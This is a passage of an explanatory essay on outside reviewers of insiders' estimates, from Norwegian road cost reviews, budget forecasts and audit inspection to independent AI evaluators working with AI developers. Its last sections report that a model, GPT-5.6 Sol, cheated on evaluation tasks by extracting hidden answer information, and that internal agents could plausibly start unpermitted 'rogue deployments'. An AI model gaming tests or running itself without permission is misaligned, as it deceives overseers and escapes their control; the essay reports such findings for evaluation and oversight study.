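Seven groups of firms and research institutes have agreements with the finance ministry to do the reviews. The finance ministry commissions each review jointly with the ministry responsible for the project, and a firm may not review a project it has already worked on. The roads authority therefore cannot choose its own reviewer, which removes much of the client-pays problem. However, the state-owned road and rail builders, Nye Veier and Bane NOR, are exempt from the second gate and arrange their own checks.

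### Did the estimates improve?

Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the scheme with 22 that went through the second gate. The earlier projects cost 13% more than their budgets on average, and 72% overran. The reviewed projects cost 11% less on average, and 27% overran. Final costs were 11% below the roads authority's estimates but only 3% below the consultants', a difference significant only at the 10% level. The researchers had expected the authority to be more accurate because it had far more experience with roads.

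Odeck and colleagues concluded that the reviews had reduced overruns without making the authority's estimates more accurate, because the authority had begun to inflate them. An agency that is blamed for going over budget, but not for coming in under it, has an obvious reason to estimate high.

The evidence for inflation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured overruns against P85, a budget with an 85% chance of being enough, which should usually be too large. Final costs in the reviewed projects varied by a standard deviation of about 17% of the budget. If those costs followed a bell curve, a correct P85 would have left the average project about 18% under budget, with 15% of projects overrunning. By this standard the authority's figures were still slightly too low. If the consultants' figures were also P85 values, with the same spread of errors, about 43% of projects would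 have exceeded them. The consultants came closer to the final cost on average, but using their figures would have given parliament less protection against overruns.

The change in budgeting may also explain part of the fall in overruns. Bakke and colleagues point out that budgets before 2000 included some allowance for uncertainty but did not use P50 and P85. A larger reserve reduces overruns even if the estimates do not improve. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* (2019), a comparison of Norway and Sweden, similarly concludes that Norway avoids some cost escalation largely by anticipating it with bigger budgets. Budgeting this way is still useful to a parliament that wants to know what it is committing to, but it does not make the roads cheaper.

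Later studies covered more projects and other sectors. Samset and Volden found in 2013 that 80% of 40 reviewed projects had stayed within parliament's budget. Bakke and colleagues got the same results for those 40 projects but added 46 that Samset and Volden had left out, using forecasts of the final cost for those that were unfinished. Well over 40% of the added projects had exceeded their budgets. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) reported overruns in about a quarter of 96 projects.

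| Study | Reviewed projects | Share over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samset and Volden, 2013 | 40, several sectors | 20% |
| Bakke and colleagues, 2014 | 86, several sectors | 38% |
| Odeck and colleagues, 2015 | 22, roads only | 27% |
| *Avoiding Cost Overrun*, 2022 | 96, several sectors | About 25% |

The samples overlap, so the four results are not independent. All the shares exceed the 15% that accurate P85 budgets would produce, but only the journalists' figure is far above it. The state building agency did better, with only 7% of about 140 small and large building projects completed over eleven years needing a bigger budget, according to a document published by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament. Many of these were probably too small for external review, so an agency may be able to keep to its budgets without outside consultants.

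### What a better comparison would need

Norway did not assign projects to review at random, so other changes after 2000 could have reduced the overruns. Odeck and colleagues tried to account for this by looking at small road projects, which the scheme did not cover. The average overrun on these projects barely changed, from 10.9% to 11.4%, so the improvement was not common to all roads. But larger projects that fell below the review threshold also improved. The researchers think the scheme influenced these projects too, since they used similar estimating procedures. Odeck had earlier suggested another explanation, that a reorganisation of the roads authority may have helped its larger projects most.

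Researchers in the Gujarat experiment could assign 473 factories at random, but Norway had only about four road projects a year that were large enough for review. If half of them had gone unreviewed, it would have taken ten years to collect twenty in each group. It would be more practical to compare projects just above the review threshold with those just below it, which no longer needed a review after the threshold rose to 750 million kroner in 2011. This comparison would work only if agencies were not keeping their estimates low to escape review. None of the Norwegian studies described here makes it.

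Who did the research also matters, because the finance ministry both runs the scheme and funds the Concept Research Programme, which produced or financed much of the evidence. Bakke and colleagues found that university researchers connected with the programme wrote reviews themselves until 2004, so for a time they were studying a scheme they took part in. Two of the first four firms to win review contracts had supported the ministry's proposal during the public consultation, and both then helped write the guidelines.

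The pool of reviewers was also small. Agencies increasingly hired the reviewing firms to write the appraisals that went through the first gate, because the requirements had become elaborate. The journalists found no firm that had reviewed its own appraisal, but one firm lost a competition to write an appraisal and then reviewed its rival's work very critically. One researcher concluded in a review that a fjord bridge was worth building, then reached the opposite conclusion for a seamen's union about a year later. He told the journalists that the calculation rules had changed in the meantime.

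The reviews also had drawbacks that do not appear in budget comparisons. In 2012 the roads authority told its ministry that it was making up alternative routes to satisfy the rules. A replacement for Norway's ageing rescue helicopters was ready for purchase in 2003, according to Bakke and colleagues, but the finance ministry insisted on a new appraisal to meet the scheme's requirements. More than a decade later the old helicopters were still flying and spending more and more time under repair.

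### Costs that grow before the vote

A project can stay within its budget and still cost far more than the government expected when it first chose the project. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) found that the estimated cost of Norwegian roads grew by 30–50% during early planning, while the average overrun during construction was negligible. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold cite a 2023 study by Eliasson in which costs in Sweden grew by 69% on average between the planning stage and the formal decision to build, then by only 1% during construction.

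The later review may come after much of the damage has been done. By then, an agency has spent years on the design, local politicians have promised the road, and the rejected alternatives have no detailed plans. The reviewers may correctly report that the project will now cost twice the original figure, but parliament no longer has a cheaper option that is equally ready.

Cantarelli and colleagues studied two large railway projects whose costs rose by 77% and 140% between the first plans and the formal decision. The politicians involved remained reluctant to stop the projects, which the researchers called "lock-in".

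Norway's early gate was meant to prevent this, but it was not enough by itself. In 27 projects that passed both gates, estimated costs grew by an average of 43% between the first gate and the second. In 2017 the government began requiring a cost target for the detailed planning stage and a log of every change to the project. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold examined 20 projects under these rules and found that estimates at the end of planning averaged only 3% above target. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because ministries set the target some time after the first gate, so the 3% excludes any growth before then. Agencies may also have met their targets by building less, and the researchers did not measure the effect on benefits.

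### British trunk roads and the traffic they generate

Norway's reviewers mostly examine one project at a time, but in Britain an outside committee examined an assumption that the Department of Transport used for nearly all its roads. The department's engineers usually assumed that a new road would change the routes people drove but not the total amount of driving. They expected traffic to grow as people became richer and bought more cars, whether or not the government built the road.

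The Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) consisted largely of academics and other specialists from outside the department. Under its chairman, the barrister Derek Wood, it compared forecasts with later traffic counts and studied how drivers respond to changes in travel time and fuel prices. No single traffic count could prove that a road had generated traffic, since nobody can observe how much traffic there would have been without it. But the different kinds of evidence agreed, and in December 1994 the committee reported that new roads generate traffic, probably quite extensively, though the amount varies widely from place to place.

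In an example with invented numbers, a new road is expected to save 10,000 drivers ten minutes each, or 100,000 minutes in total. If the road also attracts 1,000 extra trips, and the added congestion cuts the saving to seven minutes, the original drivers save 70,000 minutes. Economists usually credit new trips with half the saving, because some of these drivers barely thought the trip worth making, and this adds 3,500 minutes. The total is then 73,500 minutes, more than a quarter below the original figure, and the road might no longer be worth building.

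The department accepted the main finding and told its engineers to consider generated traffic in their appraisals. This changed the advice, but the committee's effect on decisions is harder to establish. The government made large cuts to the road programme in the mid-1990s, and the report gave ministers a technical reason for them, but the cuts had begun before it came out, when the Treasury wanted savings and protests against new roads were growing.

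### Boston's highway programme

Reviewers in Boston questioned whether the region should build its planned expressways at all. Since the late 1940s, Massachusetts highway engineers had planned a network of expressways through the city and its inner suburbs, including a ring road called the Inner Belt. They thought the growing number of cars made the roads necessary, and the federal government would pay 90% of the cost of those in the Interstate system. Opponents included residents who would lose their homes, and planners and academics from local universities who helped them challenge the engineers' case.

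Governor Francis Sargent, who had once run the state's public works department, appointed a task force under Alan Altshuler, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After the task force criticised the planning process, Sargent halted most new expressway building inside the Route 128 ring road in February 1970. The Boston Transportation Planning Review then re-examined the programme. Its consultants compared expressways with public transport and with building no new road, and residents and local officials could question the work while it was under way.

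In late 1972 Sargent cancelled the Inner Belt and the Southwest Expressway. Congress changed the law the following year so that states could spend money meant for some urban Interstates on public transport, and Boston used the money to extend and rebuild its rail lines. The decision clearly changed, but that does not prove the engineers had made a technical error. The review gave more weight to homes, neighbourhoods and public transport, and people who cared more about faster driving could have read the same analysis and built the roads. Altshuler had also become the state's transport secretary in 1971, so by the time of the cancellations the outside critic was a senior official who could act on the criticism.

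### Peer review at the Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds many of the country's locks, harbours and flood defences, and it has an interest in the answer when it calculates whether they are worth building. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, alleged that his superiors had manipulated a study to justify longer locks on the upper Mississippi, and army investigators largely supported him. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a plan to deepen the Delaware River. The Corps had claimed benefits of about $40 million a year, but the auditors found credible support for only about $13 million.

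Congress responded in 2007 by requiring independent peer review of many Corps studies, including most of those for projects costing more than $45 million. An outside organisation picks a panel of experts to examine the economic, engineering and environmental analysis. The Corps must respond in writing to the panel's report and publish both the report and its response. The law generally caps the cost of a review at $500,000, about 1% of the cost of a $45 million project. Congress raised the $45 million threshold to $200 million in 2014.

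In 2012 the auditors examined the first 49 reviews and found that they had added to the cost and length of studies, and that the Corps sometimes reviewed projects that did not need it. The panels had improved the technical quality of some reports but had generally not changed which project the Corps recommended. One reason was that the reviews often came too late. A panel usually read a draft study in which the Corps had already compared the alternatives and chosen one, so accepting a basic objection could have meant repeating years of work, while adding a paragraph to explain the original choice was much easier.

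### Timing, publication and a willing official

The panels at the Corps had technical skill, and the law required publication, but they had little influence on the choice of project. Boston's review had more influence because the governor had stopped construction first, which kept the alternatives open while the reviewers worked. SACTRA's report came too late for roads that were already open, but it corrected a method and so could affect every later appraisal. A government with few competent reviewers might therefore gain more by having them examine a shared forecasting model than by sending them to one project after another.

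Publication allowed people outside the government to use the findings. Objectors at a British road inquiry could cite SACTRA against the department's forecasts, and Boston residents could see which alternatives the consultants had considered. Publication also makes a review harder to suppress, although officials can still publish a criticism and respond to it without changing their plans.

In both Boston and Britain, someone in power had a reason to use the result, since Sargent faced strong opposition to the expressways and British ministers needed to save money. The Corps, by contrast, was responding to criticism of projects it had already chosen, often with the support of members of Congress who wanted them built in their districts. Politicians in Norway and Sweden can also get weak projects approved by bypassing the formal checks, according to *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure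 investment projects*. Three well-known cases cannot show how often a sound review fails because no one in power has a reason to use it, since a review that everyone ignores rarely becomes well known.

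## Outside advice to governments and outside inspection of a profession

A government may review only a few large road projects a year, but every finance ministry forecasts its budget, and within a year or two anyone can see how wrong the forecast was. Banks and other private forecasters often predict the same figures, so researchers can compare hundreds of pairs of insider and outsider estimates.

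### Budget forecasts

In 2000 the Greek government forecast that its deficit would fall below 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) within a year and become a surplus within three. The deficit was actually between 4% and 5%. The government responded with new optimistic forecasts every year for the next decade. Frankel and Schreger (2016) use this example in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* to explain how optimistic forecasts help cause deficits. Ministers who expect strong growth see little need to raise taxes or cut spending.

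Frankel and Schreger compared official forecasts with the average of private forecasts made within two months of them. Governments' budget forecasts were more optimistic than private ones by 0.26% of GDP one year ahead and 0.48% two years ahead. Both differences are statistically significant, although the budget samples cover only 12 and 10 countries. The 2008 financial crisis cannot explain the gap, because the study compared forecasts with each other rather than with actual outcomes.

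The gap between government and private forecasts also helped predict the government's error. For each extra 1% of GDP by which a government's budget forecast for two years ahead was more optimistic than the private one, its eventual error was about 1.2% of GDP larger. For budgets one year ahead, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Frankel and Schreger think private forecasts are more useful for identifying which governments are too optimistic than for identifying when they are.

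The most telling evidence concerns a European Union rule that limits deficits to 3% of GDP. Between 1999 and 2007, governments in the euro area rarely forecast a deficit above that limit, even when they were already running one. Neither private forecasts nor actual deficits showed such a break at 3%. General optimism would not produce a break at exactly the legal limit, so some governments were probably shaping their forecasts to satisfy the rule.

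Private forecasters were also too optimistic two years ahead, by 0.58% of GDP compared with 1.06% for governments, so using their figures would have removed a little under half of the average error. In Slovenia, private forecasts for one year ahead were worse than the government's. A study of nine advanced economies, summarised in Unassuming Economist's *How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts*, also found that private budget forecasts were typically optimistic, to degrees that varied by country.

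Outsiders can also pick up the insiders' bias while trying to learn what the insiders know. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that forecasts for 15 European countries by the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had some of the same faults as the governments' own. Merola and Pérez suggest that the agencies' staff lacked information and looked for hints of it in the official forecasts. An outsider could not easily tell whether an optimistic figure meant that the ministry knew of a rise in tax receipts or only that an election was coming.

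Many governments have given the job of checking forecasts to a fiscal council, an independent public body that assesses or produces budget forecasts and reports on public finances. The US Congressional Budget Office dates from 1974, but about two-thirds of the 39 councils at work in 2016 had opened after 2007, many of them under pressure from the European Union. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) used data from 27 EU countries to estimate the difference a council made, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. The budget forecasts in the table exclude interest payments on government debt.

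| Outcome | Estimated difference with a council | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | 0.34 percentage points lower | No |
| Optimism of budget forecasts | 0.74% of GDP lower | No |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | 0.25 percentage points larger | No |
| Size of errors in budget forecasts | 1.13% of GDP smaller | Only at the 10% level |
| Room left under deficit and spending limits | 1.06% of GDP more | Only at the 10% level |

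None of these main estimates is significant at the usual 5% level, although some variants of the last two are. The estimated effect on budget errors is about two-thirds of the average error, which is surprisingly large given that some of the newer councils seem to lack adequate money and staff. Governments that had already decided to budget more carefully may have been more willing to create a council. This is less of a concern where the European Union required one, but Beetsma and colleagues had too few countries to compare imposed councils with voluntary ones.

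They did find clearer evidence that countries with stricter budget rules produced more optimistic budget forecasts. A finance ministry, like a polluting factory, has more to gain from flattering figures when the penalty for breaking the rules is heavier.

Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026), in *Does oversight pay off*, studied a larger sample, 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Because countries introduced councils in different years, they could separate the effect of a council from other changes. Forecasts of growth, government revenue and government spending became more accurate. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four or five. Olney expected an overseer to become less of a threat with age, but these councils seem to have had more effect after several years. This may be because ministries learned that someone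 would publicise their mistakes.

Private forecasters found errors that ministries had not admitted, and fiscal councils probably improved the advice governments received. The evidence that councils changed decisions is weaker, because it rests on the uncertain estimate for deficit and spending limits. Nobody has shown that ministry officials became less biased. This is hard to test because councils examine the main forecast every year, which leaves little comparable work that officials expect to go unchecked. In Britain, the council (the Office for Budget Responsibility) writes the official forecast itself, which can make the forecast more accurate without changing how anyone at the Treasury thinks.

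### Inspecting the auditors

For almost 25 years, American firms that audited public companies also reviewed each other. The profession set up this system after accounting scandals in the 1970s, when Congress was considering stricter regulation. Each firm had to have a peer review every three years and could choose its reviewer, usually another audit firm. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewer after an unfavourable report. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed amid an accounting fraud.

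The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect these audit firms. The board hires its own inspectors and pays them from a levy on public companies, so an audit firm can't choose its inspector or withhold the fee. Inspectors visit firms annually if they have at least 100 public clients, and every three years if they have fewer. The early inspectors had left their firms after an average of 12 years in public accounting. The accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose complained that the board had given up expertise for the appearance of independence, because the old peer reviewers were practising auditors with current knowledge of their clients' industries.

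In 22 of 316 early reports on small audit firms, inspectors found mistakes that led a client to correct its published accounts, according to research by Hermanson and colleagues that Lennox and Pittman summarise. There is also evidence that auditors became more careful. Some countries refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. His 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

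Investors seem to have trusted companies' figures more under the new system. When a company announces unexpectedly high or low profits, its share price should move further if investors trust the figures. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to such news after the company's auditor came under the new system. The comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board had not yet begun to inspect.

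The 2002 act also contained other reforms that could have increased trust. To separate the effect of inspections from the effects of those reforms, Gipper and colleagues looked at small audit firms, whose first inspections the board spread over three years, and again found a stronger response after inspection. The study measures what investors believed about the audits, which may differ from how good the audits were. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory positions at the board.

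Lennox and Pittman reached a less favourable conclusion about the board's reports. They reasoned that if a report tells companies something useful about an audit firm, the firm should lose clients after a bad one. This had happened under peer review. In the year after an unfavourable opinion, 27% of audit firms had a net loss of clients and 6% had a net gain. After a report with no criticism at all, 8% had a net loss and 17% had a net gain. But across 545 of the board's inspection reports, the number of weaknesses in a report had no detectable effect on the firm's client numbers.

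The likely reason is that the board publishes less. If an audit firm fixes a problem with its quality controls within 12 months, the law keeps that criticism out of the public report. The board also gives no overall grade. Lennox and Pittman showed that clients had reacted mainly to the old peer reviews' overall opinion and quality-control weaknesses, both of which the new reports leave out.

The reports were surprisingly useful, given that firms chose their own reviewers. This may be partly because unfavourable opinions were rare, at 64 out of 1,982. A reviewer that criticised the firm that had hired it, even though it would later be reviewed itself, had probably found something serious. But a clean report therefore gave readers very little information, as Andersen's case showed.

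Researchers disagree about whether peer reviews or inspection reports better reflect audit quality. Casterella and colleagues found that firms with bad peer reviews tended to overwork their staff and take on risky clients. Gunny and Zhang linked violations in inspection reports to poorer-quality earnings figures at the firms' clients, but found no significant link for peer reviews.

Independent inspection could therefore have improved audits in general while making it harder for a company to tell a good auditor from a bad one. The secrecy gives an audit firm a strong reason to fix a problem, because fixing it keeps the criticism private. But the firm's clients and investors must then trust the board to judge whether the problem has gone away.

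An inspected firm can undermine its inspections, as a scandal at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, showed. KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, and through them obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its employees then went back and altered the files for some of those audits. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The improved files were therefore not evidence that KPMG's auditors had become less biased.

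### Team B and the CIA

In the mid-1970s some American critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. Conservatives on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a panel of outsiders to draw its own conclusions. George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed in 1976. The outsiders saw the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts, who became known as Team A.

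The most famous of Team B's three panels dealt with Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, whose members included the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the future deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz, according to Powerbase's *Team B*. They were knowledgeable, did not depend on the CIA for their careers, and had access to its data.

However, the choice of members did much to determine the result. The panel acknowledged in its report that its members were known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, later wrote that the panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*). In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the choice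 of members had produced a flawed mix of political views and biases.

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but only 235 were in service by then, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. Team B also had no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without listening for them. It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system and that American intelligence had missed it, so a lack of evidence could not count against the theory.

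The CIA had also substantially overstated the Soviet threat in its annual estimates, according to a 1989 review mentioned in the Los Angeles Times piece. If so, Team B was right that the estimates were flawed but wrong about the direction of the error. Averaging the two forecasts would not have helped, because both were probably too high. If the CIA had forecast 300 bombers, to take an invented figure, the average would have been 400, further from the truth than the CIA's own number.

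Defenders of the exercise place more weight on Team B's criticism of the CIA's methods. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) reprints parts of the panel's report with a sympathetic introduction, which says that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the panel identified, such as looking at each of an adversary's weapons programmes in isolation. This criticism could be sound even though the bomber forecast was wrong.

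Team B's effect on advice and decisions is uncertain. The official estimate that followed in 1976 took a more alarming view of Soviet aims, but those involved disagreed about how much the outsiders had contributed to the change. American military spending rose sharply in the early 1980s, when several of Team B's members held government posts. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and voters had elected Ronald Reagan, so the rise may have had little to do with Team B's report.

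Warnke thought outside experts might usefully assess Soviet weapons but that an independent analysis of Soviet objectives was impractical. Analysts could eventually count bombers and show that a panel had overestimated them. But almost any evidence about Soviet leaders' intentions could fit opposing views, so the panel members' prior beliefs had much more influence on their conclusions. An official who asks outsiders to judge intentions should therefore take more care to choose people who disagree with each other as well as with the insiders.

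### Pandemic advice in the United Kingdom

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's advisers disagreed too little. The government had planned mainly for influenza, and it relied on that plan early in 2020 although Covid-19 was a different disease. The public inquiry into the pandemic, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* says that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing opinions and that "groupthink" often weakened their advice. Ministers, who often had no special training in emergencies, received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and often failed to challenge it. According to Civil Service World's *Groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*, the full report called groupthink a "systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers,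 and placed most of the blame on the leaders of the organisations responsible for emergency planning.

These findings describe professional capture without any obvious payment or favour. Specialists who had spent years preparing for influenza defined what a sensible plan looked like, and few people outside the field could object. The inquiry knew in hindsight that the advisers had agreed on the wrong threat, but it could not tell how often similar agreement had led to good advice.

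Hallett recommended that the civil service regularly bring in external "red teams", groups that attack a plan to find its weaknesses. They would examine the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind emergency planning, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The government replied in January 2025 that it would strengthen red teaming at the centre of government and clarify when departments should use it. It did not mention using outside teams, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

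An internal red team is useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as a warehouse with too few masks, but it is less likely to challenge an assumption that its colleagues and managers share. Outsiders would also have to be chosen carefully. A red team of university influenza specialists might have approved the influenza plan, and if the civil service picks its own challengers, it has much the same power over them as a company has over an auditor it picks.

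Better criticism would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In 2016 British health officials held Exercise Alice, which was based on an imagined outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease. It led them to ask for a study of quarantine and self-isolation, but the country entered 2020 without a detailed plan for using either on a large scale. Insiders had already noticed part of the problem, and the inquiry found that the government had failed to learn enough from past exercises.

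The British inquiry therefore identified an error after the damage was done, but it did not test the proposed remedy. Its report somewhat changed official policy on red teams, though it is unknown whether advisers will express more disagreement before the next emergency.

### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

Governments can also hear from outsiders who are neither advisers nor inspectors. A university or a consumer group can give US officials evidence through public comments on draft rules, without being invited to join a committee. Wendy Wagner feared that industry would flood this process with technical material. A November 2026 study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence people had submitted on AI.

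Researchers at the University of Washington collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files they could not read, leaving 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In a sample that people had also marked by hand, the software found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the form of the citation.

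Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group, but in comments of equal length, universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture regulators through information.

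That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Wagner was concerned about the volume of technical material, but the main comparisons hold comment length constant, which removes much of the effect she described. The researchers also left out reports and other documents attached to comments, where a company might well put its technical data. And a company can make a detailed technical claim from its own engineers' knowledge without citing anything, which would make the claim harder for an agency to check.

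Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. A company may therefore submit a short comment and leave the detailed argument to an association it helps fund. Counting the two separately makes industry's case look less well supported than it is.

The study also tested whether commenters cited their own organisations' work. Just over half did so at least once, and businesses did not do so reliably more often than others. Only 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An official who wants a wider range of evidence should check who produced each source, because universities can cite themselves as much as companies do.

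About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, which are released before formal peer review. The researchers found no reliable difference in this share between types of commenter once they allowed for differences between organisations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

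Counting citations does not show whether the evidence was good or whether it changed anything. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation, so the researchers could not compare the comments with final rules. The study cites Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which suggests that agencies often acknowledge a comment without following it. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text of the rule.

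## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

People who comment on draft AI rules mostly cite published material, but much of what officials would want to know about a leading AI model is unpublished. Only the developer sees how the model behaved in training or what it does when the company's own staff use it. AI evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or examine a developer's safety practices, can learn these things only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI has supported outside testing of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In 2026, several evaluators worked inside the companies, on terms that changed from month to month.

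### Donations, fees and free computing

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Californian non-profit. It studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models might covertly work against their developers. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how AI models behave. The American and British governments also have testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Governments pay these testers, but OpenAI gives them access under voluntary agreements, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

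METR is funded mostly by donations and earns a little by advising the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept "significant free tokens", or free use of the companies' models, for both its evaluations and its own research. During six days at OpenAI in July and August, it used about $400,000 of free computing. METR therefore depends on the companies for computing power, much as many university researchers do.

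Apollo Research generally charges the companies it works for a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should model their field on larger, well-established industries, at least until there is a better way to fund evaluation. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of its work, and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it.

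Charging for evaluations has practical advantages, since evaluators who rely on donations can grow only as fast as their donors allow, and donors also have views about AI. But while Apollo can refuse a fee that depends on its findings, it cannot stop a company that dislikes them from declining to commission another report. This is a common weakness of arrangements in which the client pays, and it matters more in AI because an evaluator that loses one leading developer as a client has few others to turn to.

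METR doesn't take a fee, but it still needs the company to invite it back. In the earlier calculation, B was what a reviewer gained by pleasing the client. For METR, B would be future access instead of future income.

David Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but that statement doesn't cover investors. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn has also spent years funding work on the dangers of AI, so it is hard to say whether a donor like him would prefer a favorable or a critical report on Anthropic.

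By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the critics would need to show that METR had actually gone easy on Anthropic. METR's published reviews contain little evidence of this. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic had cited about the use of its models was weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

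For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has seen both drafts can tell readers whether the redacted passages matter.

### Companies that could leave quietly

In February 2026 METR began a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. In May METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission,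 but could not have made them hard to stop.

The four companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considered a clear improvement on some earlier agreements. They could, however, remove confidential material before publication. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw before approving the use of its information, in which case METR would not reveal that the company had taken part.

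This option to leave silently makes the result harder to interpret. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen the same four names and concluded that the industry was safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but under the terms, nobody outside could have found out.

METR was unusually frank about how it used its discretion. It wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when they were fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but an official choosing between two developers' models would probably find a comparison more useful than anything else in the report.

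Few reviewers in any field have described this kind of influence on themselves so directly. A second evaluator could not easily detect such influence, because the first can leave out a comparison without reporting anything false. In Gujarat, by contrast, a backcheck could expose a false reading.

### The right to block a conclusion

The terms were worse in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the check did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

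The evaluation also showed how much a reported number can depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

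| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the figure that suited the company and defended the choice as a reasonable method.

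### Six days at OpenAI

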